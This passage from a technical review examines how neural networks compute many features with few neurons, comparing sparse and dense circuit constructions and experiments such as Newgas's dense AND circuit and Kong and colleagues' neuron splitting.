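The feature-level connections are sparse. With m' = 10,000 ANDs and constant factors set to one, there are √m' ln m' = 921 neurons, and each belongs to about 100 of the 10,000 channels. Each neuron therefore reads about 200 of the 20,000 input features. This is enough because the layer has to cover only the chosen pairs of features.

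An input that belongs to several ANDs connects to all their channels. If two active inputs each belong to t ANDs, they both connect by chance to about t² log² m'/n of the same neurons and can wrongly activate them. If t is at most m'^(1/4), which is ten for 10,000 ANDs, there are at most log m' such neurons, a manageable number.

For inputs that belong to more ANDs than this, Adler and Shavit use a method like that of Hänni and colleagues. Each input connects to each neuron at random with probability m'^(−1/4), regardless of which ANDs it belongs to. There are fewer than 2m'^(3/4) such inputs, because the m' ANDs have only 2m' inputs in total, counting repeats. In the example, fewer than 2,000 inputs each connect to a given neuron with probability 0.1, so a neuron again receives input from at most about 200 features. A third method handles pairs that combine a frequently used input with a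 rarely used one.

Together, these methods compute any list of m' pairwise ANDs with a constant number of layers and on the order of √m' log m' neurons, which is close to the lower bound. The main guarantee allows only two active inputs. For k active inputs, the width increases by a factor of order k × 2ᵏ × log m, so the method is impractical when many inputs are active.

### Sparse between features, dense between neurons

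Multiplying two sparse matrices can produce a dense one. Consider the reordering matrix CPD, and suppose each feature connects to c neurons. An entry of the matrix links one old neuron to one new neuron. It is nonzero if at least one feature uses the old neuron before the reordering and the new neuron after it. The average number of such features is

λ = m × (c/n)² = mc²/n²

If the connections are random, the fraction of nonzero entries is about 1 − e^(−λ). Since c is of order log m and n is of order √m log m, λ is constant, and so is the fraction of nonzero entries. The physical fan-in therefore grows in proportion to n. To estimate how many bits the parameters need, Adler and Shavit model the entries in a way that corresponds to λ = 1, which makes about 63% of them nonzero.

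In the 921-neuron example, each neuron carries only 1% of the 10,000 output features, but after the multiplication it has connections from about 580 of the 921 neurons in the previous layer.

A working network needs a somewhat lower density, because interference also depends on λ. With k active features, the decoding errors in an output neuron average kλ. Keeping this below 1/4 with two active features requires λ below 1/8, so at most about 12% of the entries are nonzero. The fan-in is then a smaller fraction of the width, but it still grows in proportion to it.

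The following figures are for a layer that reorders 10,000 features, with ten neurons per feature and two features active at a time:

| Neurons | Features per neuron | Feature-level fan-in | Physical fan-in | Average interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 632 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 50 | 442 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 3.3 | 33 | 316 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 20 | 196 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.02 |

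The first two layers would fail because their interference is too high. In the others, the physical fan-in is about ten times the feature-level fan-in, because each new neuron connects to ten old neurons for each of its features. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 neurons raises the total number of connections only from 885,000 to 995,000, but cuts the interference by a factor of 25. In this scheme, spreading a similar number of connections over more neurons makes the computation more reliable.

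Hänni and colleagues' method for deep networks has the same structure. After each computing layer, they insert a correction layer that decodes the features, writes them in a new sparse code and rounds the results. This stops errors from growing with depth, and a network of width n can imitate a logical circuit of width about n^1.5. The correction layer's weights are again the product of a sparse feature-level matrix and a decoder.

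*Compressed Computation* (2025) observes that constructions of this kind generally use sparse weights to limit interference, although the trained network in that paper has a dense circuit. The observation is true of the connections between features, but the weight matrices themselves need not be sparse once the network's inputs are in superposition.

Most of these constructions would still work under a limit on feature-level fan-in. They would fail under the same limit on physical fan-in, because each neuron has to combine many others to isolate the few features it needs.

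### Using more layers instead of more connections

Dense matrices are convenient for these constructions but not necessary if the network can be much deeper. Suppose a dense layer multiplies n inputs by an n-by-n matrix with no negative entries, as Adler and Shavit's reordering layer does. A deeper network can do the same calculation with 2n neurons per layer. Half of them hold the inputs and shift them one place around a circle at each layer. The other half hold running totals, each of which adds the input currently beside it, multiplied by the correct weight, at every layer.

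After n layers, every total includes a contribution from every input, so the result equals that of the dense layer. No neuron has more than two input connections. Since all the values are positive or zero, the ReLUs leave them unchanged until the last layer applies the bias. If m' is greater than 2n, every layer remains in superposition.

The running totals can also add several inputs at once. If each total adds r inputs per layer, the calculation needs n/r layers and a fan-in of r + 1. For 1,000 inputs, ten layers with a fan-in of 101 would replace one dense layer. This doesn't reduce the total number of connections, which is slightly above the original million in this example and about three million when the fan-in is two.

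A limit on fan-in therefore doesn't rule out computation in superposition if the network can have enough layers. When the number of computed features is close to the maximum, this tradeoff between fan-in and layers can't be improved by much, because the earlier counting limit requires the fan-in multiplied by the number of layers to be close to n, apart from logarithmic factors.

For milder superposition, the known constructions use far more connections than the counting limit requires. To reorder 10,000 features with 5,000 neurons, the limit requires about two connections per neuron, but the compress-and-decompress layer uses 196. Reading each feature from five of its ten neurons would roughly halve this, but each stray signal would be twice as large. It remains open whether a different construction could bring the physical fan-in close to the counting limit with only a few layers, or whether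 a guarantee for every input requires a much higher fan-in.

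## What do small networks learn when connections are unrestricted?

The constructions in the previous section show that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. Researchers have trained several small networks with unrestricted connections and too few neurons to give each function its own. Some learned dense circuits and others learned sparse codes.

### The absolute-value experiment

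In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each input. The inputs ranged from −1 to 1 and were often zero. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

They then trained networks with 100 features of decreasing importance and 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 absolute values exactly. Each neuron computed one feature when inputs were dense, but when inputs were sparse enough, the networks computed more features by sharing neurons. At intermediate sparsity, neurons for the most important features tended to stay dedicated to them, while some other neurons became highly polysemantic.

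Some of the shared neurons had weights of unequal size. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it adds a correct 1 to the first output and a false 4 to the second. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, it adds a correct 1 to the second output and a false ¼ to the first. With equal weights, both false signals would be 1. The large false signal did not reach the final output because, when x₁ was active, another neuron inhibited the second output strongly enough to make its total negative, and the output ReLU turned that into zero. This arrangement reduces interference but requires extra connections.

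### A dense circuit for pairwise ANDs

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks on the universal-AND task from the previous section. The standard network had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons. Each input had its own input line and each AND had its own output, so only the hidden neurons were in short supply. A linear readout connected every hidden neuron to every output. Most pairs have no active input, so the loss gave equal total weight to pairs with zero, one and two active inputs. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

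The trained network was fully dense. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. The weights average almost zero, so unrelated active inputs raise a neuron's total about as much as they lower it.

For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights from those two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

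| Class | Weights from x₁, x₂ | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only x₂ | Only x₁ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. As in the random dense layer from the previous section, the readout adds neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. For a different pair of inputs, the same neurons fall into different classes, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. Other combinations of the four classes give other functions, such as (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is active.

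Other active inputs change these values, but the readout averages over many neurons in each class. With three active inputs and 1,000 neurons, the weights above give an average reading of 1.05 for a true AND and zero for a false one. The typical variation is 0.03 for a true AND, 0.06 for a false one with one of its two inputs active, and 0.12 for a false one with neither active.

Newgas found the same dense circuit at almost every width tested, up to 10,000 neurons, although 4,950 would be enough to give every AND its own neuron. A shortage of neurons therefore does not explain why the widest networks had polysemantic neurons. The design broke down when about ten or more inputs were active, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of those networks simply output about 0.4(x₁ + x₂).

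Training the first layer may also have made little difference. When Newgas fixed that layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared. Two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. Networks start training with dense random weights, which already make the ANDs readable, so there was little pressure to remove connections.

### Comparing the errors of dense and sparse circuits

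Newgas also estimated why training would prefer this circuit to the sparse one of Hänni and colleagues, in which each neuron reads each input with probability q. Suppose k inputs are active. The number of unrelated active inputs that a sparse neuron reads has a variance of about kq(1 − q). The readout averages the nq² neurons that read both inputs of a pair, so its variance is about

kq(1 − q) / (nq²) ≈ k/(nq)

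when q is small. In the dense circuit, each class contains a fixed share of the n neurons, so averaging divides the variance by a constant times n. However, the noise in each neuron has a typical size proportional to √k, which blurs the differences between the classes. The readout has to amplify these differences by a factor of about √k, and this multiplies the variance by another k. The result is of order k²/n.

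The dense circuit therefore has the lower variance when k²/n < k/(nq), or equivalently when k < 1/q. With the q that Hänni and colleagues use, this holds if k grows more slowly than √n/log² m.

Newgas presents this as an approximation. It treats the other inputs as independent noise, assumes that the ReLU multiplies the variance by a constant, and ignores constant factors, which matter in small networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, 1/q is 1.5, so the condition fails for three active inputs, but training still produced the dense circuit.

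The comparison also leaves out the sparse readout's systematic error, the average false reading of (k − 1)q described earlier. The dense circuit's subtraction method can remove this error too. The readout takes the average of the neurons that read both inputs, subtracts the averages of those that read only one, and adds the average of those that read neither.

With this readout, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, the typical error is about 0.10 for the sparse layer with a fan-in of 20 and about 0.07 for the dense circuit. In both cases, pairs with zero, one and two active inputs are weighted equally, and the readout is scaled so that a true AND averages 1. Removing 80% of the input connections therefore increases the error by only about 40%. The readout still connects to every neuron, so this result assumes no limit on output connections.

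### What a fan-in limit does to the sparse circuit

Since q = f/m, the approximate variance of the sparse circuit is km/(nf). Halving the fan-in at a fixed width therefore doubles the variance, as long as enough neurons still read each pair. The following figures are for the original readout, which only averages the neurons that read both inputs, again with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs:

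| Fan-in | Neurons per pair | Average false reading | Typical variation | Pairs that no neuron reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 400 |

The false readings are for pairs with one active input. A tighter limit makes them more variable but lowers their average, because each neuron receives fewer unrelated inputs. For this readout, a fan-in of 10 is better overall than one of 40. At a fan-in of 5, about 8% of the pairs have no neuron that reads both inputs, so the layer can't compute their ANDs.

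### How weight penalties affect density

Newgas gives weight decay as a further reason for the dense circuit. Suppose an output averages r equally informative neurons, giving each a weight of 1/r. The penalties on these weights are:

| Neurons averaged | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

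If each neuron has independent noise with variance σ², averaging also reduces the error to σ²/r. With a weight decay of strength λ, the total cost is (σ² + λ)/r. This always falls as r increases, so the best readout uses every neuron. If each nonzero weight costs λ instead, the total is

σ²/r + λr

which is lowest at r = σ/√λ. For σ² = 1 and λ = 0.01, the best readout uses ten neurons, however many are available. The same task can therefore favour a dense or a sparse solution depending on the penalty. A dense circuit that training found under weight decay is not evidence that the task needs dense connections.

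This calculation assumes that the hidden neurons already exist because other outputs use them. If an output needs its own copies, weight decay doesn't favour spreading. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) explains that doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so weight decay favours input and output weight vectors of equal length. Each neuron's penalty is then proportional to the product of the two lengths, so replacing one neuron with ten copies, each with a tenth of its effect, leaves the total penalty the same.

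Weight decay favors sharing neurons between outputs. Suppose two outputs need the same hidden function, each with a weight of 1, and the neuron's input weights have length one. Two separate neurons incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a shared neuron incurs √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Shenouda and colleagues show that weight decay therefore encourages solutions in which each neuron contributes to every output.

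*The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) found that this can make a network learn very different functions from those learned by networks trained on each output separately, whether or not the outputs are similar. Weight decay can therefore encourage polysemantic neurons even when a network has more neurons than it needs, as Newgas's widest networks did.

### The dispute over compressed computation

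In another series of experiments, a network with 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 input features, which lie between −1 and 1 and are usually zero. A simple solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and outputs zero for the rest. When one of these dropped features is active, it is negative half the time, and zero is then the correct output. When it is positive, the squared error averages 1/3. The mean squared error for an active feature is therefore 1/6 if it is dropped and 1/12, or 0.083, averaged over all 100 features.

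Braun and colleagues introduced this task in 2025 and trained a network that did better than 0.083, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) found a different explanation. The network had a residual connection, which carries the inputs past the neurons to the output. It also stored the features in random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so the residual connection slightly mixed them. To correct for this mixing, the neurons had to compute ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where M is a matrix that combines different inputs.

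When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without mixing. The advantage also increased with the size of M, up to a point. The advantage therefore seems to have come from the linear term Mx and not from computing extra ReLUs. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism is still unexplained.

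Sharing neurons does little to reduce squared error here. Suppose one feature at a time is active with value 1, and write the network's 100 responses as the columns of a matrix. The correct matrix is the identity. Since every response passes through 50 neurons and a linear readout, the network's matrix has rank at most 50, so its total squared error is at least 50. A network that gives 50 features a neuron each and drops the other 50 has an error of exactly 50, so sharing neurons cannot reduce the error further in this case.

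### A sparse code learned without a connection limit

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. With squared error, their network still learned half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than if it had ignored half of them. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also led to evenly spread errors.

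The calculation with one active feature shows why. Dropping 50 features gives a total fourth-power error of 50. If the network instead shares its neurons as evenly as possible, each feature's response to itself is 0.5, and the remaining squared error is spread over 9,900 small false signals. The fourth-power error is then about 6.3. Multiplying every response by 1.64 reduces this error to about 0.56 and raises each feature's response to itself to 0.82.

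Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a response of about 0.81. The calculation predicts an advantage over dropping features of about 90-fold, but the trained network's advantage was 28-fold, probably because its false signals were uneven and several features were often active at once.

Each feature in the trained network had large weights to only 5–7 neurons, and each neuron had large weights from only 10–12 features. About 11% of the input weights were large, averaging 0.34, and the rest were close to −0.02. When a single positive feature is active, the ReLU sets the negative signals from the small weights to zero, so removing those weights would make no difference on such inputs.

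The readout was also less dense than the term "pseudoinverse" suggests. The features' sets of neurons overlapped so little that the pseudoinverse was close to the transpose of the input weights, so each output relied mainly on the few neurons that its feature activated.

The exact pattern of connections mattered little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks by hand with five neurons per feature and only three adjustable numbers. The loss was about 12% higher than the trained network's when they kept the overlaps between features small and even, and 90% higher when the overlaps were random.

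These results suggest that a fan-in limit of about 12 would barely affect this network, which would still compute two features per neuron. That would be evidence against the hypothesis that limiting connections removes superposition, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not train networks with such a limit. The contrast with Newgas's dense circuit also does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the two experiments used different tasks.

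Borobia and colleagues tested the effect of the loss more widely, in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. After training with squared error, a linear readout with a threshold could fail in the worst case even with a single active feature. After training with the fourth-power loss, the number of active features at which it could fail rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest. The advantage over an untrained random code shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks widened, so random connections came close to matching the trained ones.

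### A learned Bloom filter

A third kind of loss also led to a sparse code. Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) trained a small ReLU network to take a few tokens from a large vocabulary and give each of them equal probability. The loss measured the difference between the correct and predicted probabilities. The network learned a random-looking set of neurons for each token. Its hidden layer roughly marked which neurons belonged to any input token, and a token received high probability if all of its neurons were marked.

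This closely resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. False reports occur when other tokens happen to mark all of an absent token's neurons. The trained network behaved this way, although its weights are only partly understood.

The standard analysis of Bloom filters shows how fan-in affects such a code. If k features are active and each marks c of the n neurons at random, the probability of a false report for any one inactive feature is about

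(1 − e^(−kc/n))ᶜ

For a given number of neurons, this is lowest when kc/n = ln 2, or about 0.69. Since kc/n equals kf/m, the best fan-in is about 0.69m/k, which for 10,000 features with ten active is about 690. With at most one false report per 100 inputs, the requirements at different fan-ins are:

| Fan-in | Neurons per feature | Neurons needed | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 690 | 20 | 290 | 34 |
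| 100 | 6 | 600 | 17 |
| 10 | 3 | 3,000 | 3.3 |

At every fan-in in the table, this code needs fewer neurons than the linear readouts in the earlier estimate, because the hidden layer first reduces each neuron's value to on or off. Even at a fan-in of ten, the code holds more than three features per neuron.

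## Does spreading the same connections over more neurons reduce interference?

Testing the effect of a limit on connections requires training networks with one. Kong and colleagues did this through fixed-connection widening. They trained a small dense network, split each neuron into α sub-neurons, divided its inputs among them, and continued training. The total number of nonzero weights stayed the same, so each sub-neuron had about 1/α of the original neuron's connections.

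### The Boolean task

The main test groups on/off variables into clauses of four, with each variable in only one clause. A clause is true when all four of its variables are on, and the network must output whether at least one clause is true. Each clause counts as a feature, so a task with 8 clauses has 32 variables and 8 features.

Half of the examples contain a true clause, so guessing is right 50% of the time. About half of the rest are near misses, in which a clause has three of its four variables on. Unrelated variables are on in every kind of example, so counting the variables that are on is not enough.

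Suppose a neuron receives the variables of two clauses, x₁ to x₄ and x₅ to x₈, with weights of 1 and a bias of −3. If the variables are 0 or 1, the neuron correctly outputs 1 when one clause is true and the other four variables are off. But it also outputs 1 when only x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ are on, although neither clause is true.

Splitting this neuron by clause removes the error. One sub-neuron reads x₁ to x₄ and the other reads x₅ to x₈, both with a bias of −3. Together they still have eight input connections. When x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ are on, each sub-neuron has only two active inputs, so it outputs zero.

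A random split can make things worse. Suppose one sub-neuron gets x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆, and the other gets x₃, x₄, x₇ and x₈. If the first clause is true, each has two active inputs. Each also has two active inputs when x₁, x₂, x₇ and x₈ are on, even though neither clause is true. With equal weights, the sub-neurons can't distinguish the two cases.

### How the splitting works

Each sub-neuron keeps the original neuron's weights for its share of the inputs and gets a copy of the bias and output weights. Copying the output weights would raise the total number of weights, so Kong and colleagues remove the smallest weights in the network to keep the total the same. For example, a dense network with 32 inputs, 8 neurons and one output has 256 input weights and 8 output weights, or 264 in total. Splitting each neuron in two gives 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, which makes 256 input weights and 16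 output weights. Removing eight weights brings the total back to 264.

Splitting a neuron changes what the network computes, because applying a ReLU to a sum is not the same as applying it to two parts and adding the results. The network therefore needs further training.

In the example with 8 clauses and 8 original neurons, the dense network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised this to 88.7%, and splitting them so that each clause's variables stayed together raised it to 99.4%. Random splitting gave almost half of the improvement without using any information about the clauses.

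However, eight neurons are already enough for eight clauses. Each neuron could read only the four variables of one clause, with a bias that keeps it at zero unless all four are on. The output would be on whenever any neuron is active. This network would make no errors and need only 32 input connections. The dense network could have learned this solution by setting its other 224 input weights to zero, but training didn't produce it. The interference in this example therefore comes from the weights that training produced, not from having fewer neurons than features.

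Other tests did have more features than neurons. With 8 original neurons, the benefit of splitting grew as Kong and colleagues increased the number of clauses to about 16, then levelled off or declined as they added more. With 8 clauses, the benefit shrank as the number of original neurons increased.

### Image classifiers

The same method improved small image classifiers on FashionMNIST, which has images of ten kinds of clothing, and CIFAR-100, which has images of 100 kinds of object. The network received raw pixels for FashionMNIST and the output of CLIP, a pretrained image model, for CIFAR-100. The dense and split networks trained for the same total time.

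| Dataset | Original neurons | Dense accuracy | After random splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The improvement nearly disappears in wider networks. In another CIFAR-100 test, a layer of 32 neurons split with α = 4 matched the accuracy of a dense layer with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. This reduction in weights is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from the results for four neurons.

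Kong and colleagues argue that the gain from random splitting depends on the number of features per neuron, and they tested this by varying the number of CIFAR-100 classes. With all 100 classes, the gain fell from 5.9 percentage points at 10 neurons to 0.9 at 25. When the number of classes grew with the network, at four classes per neuron, the gain did not decline steadily. It was 0.8 points at 10 neurons, 2.3 at 15, 1.3 at 20 and 0.9 at 25. These results support the argument, although the number of classes is only a rough substitute for the number of features.

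Image tasks have no known clauses, so the informed method had to estimate which inputs belong together. It grouped inputs with similar patterns of first-layer weights and kept each group in one sub-neuron. This method did no better than random splitting on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-100 with CLIP. Kong and colleagues suspect that the groups did not match the real features.

Some of the gains have little to do with interference. When a network had to learn its image features and classifier together, with 512 features and 8 neurons, the dense version stayed at 1% accuracy, no better than guessing. Random splitting raised this to 14.9%, and informed splitting to 42.3%. A dense layer of 8 neurons had reached 57.8% with CLIP's features, so 8 neurons can do far better than chance. Here splitting seems to have fixed a failure to train.

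### How likely is a random neuron to read a whole clause?

Kong and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, in which they replace r dense neurons with αr neurons that each read a random 1/α of the variables. Here C is the number of clauses, and k is the number of variables per clause, not the number of active features.

A neuron covers a clause if it reads all k of its variables. When there are many variables, the chance of this is about α^(−k). The chance that all αr neurons fail to cover a given clause is therefore about

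(1 − α^(−k))^(αr) ≈ e^(−r/α^(k−1))

The chance that at least one clause is uncovered is at most C times this. Keeping it below ε requires

r > α^(k−1) × ln(C/ε)

For α = 2, k = 4, C = 8 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 8 × ln 160, or about 41 original neurons, but the example has only eight.

The exact requirement is even higher, because α^(−k) overstates the chance when there are few variables. A neuron that reads 16 of 32 variables covers a given clause with probability

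(16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) = 0.051

instead of 1/16. This raises the requirement to about 49 original neurons. With 16 half-connected neurons, the chance that at least one covers a given clause is 1 − 0.949¹⁶, or about 56%. On average, about 4.5 of the eight clauses are covered, and the chance that all eight are covered is only about 1%.

These figures assume that each neuron's inputs are chosen independently of the others'. In the actual method, each original neuron's two sub-neurons split its inputs, which raises the chance of covering a given clause to only about 57%.

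Random splitting works better than coverage alone would suggest. A network that detected every covered clause and never gave a false alarm would be right on all negative examples and about 56% of positive ones, for an accuracy of 78%. The randomly split network reached 88.7%. The split may have been lucky, but the network can also use partial evidence. Two neurons that each read two variables of a clause can both raise the output when the clause is true. This sometimes causes errors, but the output only has to be on the correct side of a threshold.

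### Collisions do not explain the advantage of informed splitting

The second part of the theory concerns collisions, which occur when one neuron covers two clauses. In the dense layer every neuron covers every clause, so the number of collisions is r × C(C − 1)/2. A sparse neuron covers two given clauses with probability about α^(−2k), and there are α times as many neurons. The number of collisions therefore falls by a factor of about α^(2k−1), which is 128 for α = 2 and k = 4.

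Exact calculations for the example give the following averages, assuming that clause splitting puts four clauses in each sub-neuron:

| Layer | Neurons that cover each clause | Collisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 224 | 78.7% |
| Random split | 0.8 | 0.55 | 88.7% |
| Clause split | 8 | 96 | 99.4% |

Random splitting reduces collisions about 400-fold, more than the formula predicts. But clause splitting produces far fewer errors than random splitting despite having about 175 times as many collisions, so the number of collisions is a poor guide to accuracy.

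One reason is that a collision only means that a neuron could respond to both clauses, but training can set the weights from one of them to zero. After clause splitting, there are enough suitable neurons to give each clause two of its own. After random splitting, many clauses have no suitable neuron, and training can't restore the missing connections.

The collision count also leaves out neurons that read all of one clause and only part of another. A half-connected neuron that covers one clause also reads 12 unrelated variables, whether the split was random or by clause. These variables can interfere even if they don't include another complete clause.

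The difference between random and informed splitting disappeared when the network could learn to mix its inputs. With a trainable layer of weights before the split neurons, both methods raised accuracy from 80.2% to 85.7% on a task with 8 clauses and 8 original neurons. Each input to the split layer was then a learned mixture of all 32 variables. A neuron that read only half of the mixtures could still respond to every variable, so here too a limit on physical fan-in did not limit feature-level fan-in. As a result, a random split no longer left clauses uncovered.

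### Measuring interference by capacity

To test whether splitting reduces interference, Kong and colleagues used a measure called capacity, from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. If wᵢ is the column of weights for feature i, the capacity of that feature is

(wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and interference lowers this towards zero. Each feature in the earlier pentagon has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, and each feature in an opposite pair has 0.5.

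Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons. The five features of the pentagon, the four features of two opposite pairs, and two perpendicular features with a neuron each all have a total capacity of 2, the limit for two neurons. A high total therefore doesn't mean that features are free of interference, unless it is close to the number of features.

For 32 variables, the average total capacity rose from 3.94 in the dense network to 6.85 after random splitting and 6.98 after clause splitting. The maximum was 8 in every case, because each of the eight clauses can have a capacity of at most 1. The dense network could have reached this maximum with its eight neurons. Adding neurons therefore did not raise the limit, and the increase shows that interference fell.

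But adding neurons usually reduces interference even if nothing else changes, since random columns are closer to perpendicular in a wider layer. To estimate this effect, we need to know how many neurons the split networks had, which depends on α. The results don't include α, so we have to infer it from another row, where the average total capacity for 128 variables was 16.87 after clause splitting. With α = 2, the total could not exceed 16, because there would be only 16 neurons. That row must therefore use a larger α, presumably 4, the only other value in the paper's Boolean experiments.

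For comparison, these are the totals for random columns of equal length:

| Clauses | 8 neurons | 16 neurons | 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 32 | 6.8 | 11 | 16.5 |

If α is 4 throughout, going from 8 to 32 neurons would raise the capacity of eight random columns by about 2.2. The measured increase was about 3, so the extra neurons alone could account for roughly three quarters of it. With α = 2, they could account for about 40%. For 32 clauses, the measured total of 16.87 is barely above the 16.5 for random columns, so the number of neurons could account for nearly all of the increase.

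The reduction in interference is real, but it comes mainly from having more neurons and would also occur in a wider dense layer. As calculated earlier, random codes have a mean squared interference of 1/n, however many connections each feature has. Splitting gets this benefit without adding nonzero weights.

Capacity also doesn't explain why clause splitting was more accurate than random splitting. At 32 variables, the two methods had almost the same capacity, but their accuracies in the example differed by more than ten percentage points.

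Kong and colleagues also report that, at 32 variables, random splitting reduced the average cosine similarity between two neurons' input weights from 0.29 to 0.17. Most or all of this drop follows directly from the method. If two neurons each keep a random half of their inputs, they share only a quarter of the original inputs, while the length of each weight vector falls by a factor of √2. This halves their cosine similarity on average before further training. Sub-neurons from the same original neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is zero.

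Kong and colleagues found more direct evidence by tracing which connections contribute to the output when a given clause is true. In networks split by clause, a smaller share of connections generally contributed to two or more clauses. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and the difference was small in some configurations.

### What happens when sub-neurons can share inputs

Splitting adds neurons and also gives the sub-neurons of each original neuron separate inputs. To test whether the separation matters, Kong and colleagues built a control network with the same number of sub-neurons and the same number of nonzero weights. Each sub-neuron chose its inputs at random, so different sub-neurons could read the same input. The results for CIFAR-100 with CLIP were:

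| Original neurons | Dense | Overlapping inputs | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that widening alone is not enough and that the neurons need separate inputs. This fits the results for 32 or more neurons, where the control, a widened network with overlapping inputs, did worse than the dense network. But the largest gains were in the narrowest networks, where the control achieved nearly all of the improvement. At 8 neurons, widening with overlapping inputs gained 7 points, and separating the inputs added only 1 more.

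The extra point may not come from fewer collisions either. If two sub-neurons each choose half of the inputs independently, both miss a given input 25% of the time. With four sub-neurons that each choose a quarter, all four miss it 32% of the time. The control therefore discards about a quarter to a third of the original neuron's trained connections and duplicates some of the others. Giving the sub-neurons separate inputs keeps all but the few connections that the method removes to compensate for the extra output weights. The control's lower accuracy could therefore come from more interference or from losing useful connections.

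The collision formula doesn't settle this, because it assumes that neurons' inputs are chosen independently. It therefore describes the control better than the actual method and doesn't explain the difference between them.

The benefit of splitting doesn't come simply from removing random weights during training. DropConnect temporarily removes a different random set of weights at each training step, which can prevent a network from relying too heavily on any one of them. With 8 original neurons, a DropConnect version of the widened network reached 54.9%, below the dense network's 57.8%.

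Which inputs each sub-neuron received mattered little in these tests. In one CIFAR-100 experiment with 8 original neurons, a regular pattern that gave each sub-neuron two of every four consecutive weights reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for random splitting.

### Earlier studies of width at a fixed number of weights

Researchers had already found that wider networks can do better with the same number of weights. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, chose random connections before training and never changed them. They compared versions of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large image dataset. The sparse networks all had 11.7 million weights:

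| Width | Dense accuracy | Dense weights | Sparse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.03% | 11.7 million | – |
| 90 | 69.11% | 22.8 million | 69.56% |
| 128 | 70.22% | 45.7 million | 70.02% |
| 181 | 70.91% | 90.7 million | 70.66% |
| 256 | 71.89% | 180.6 million | 70.53% |

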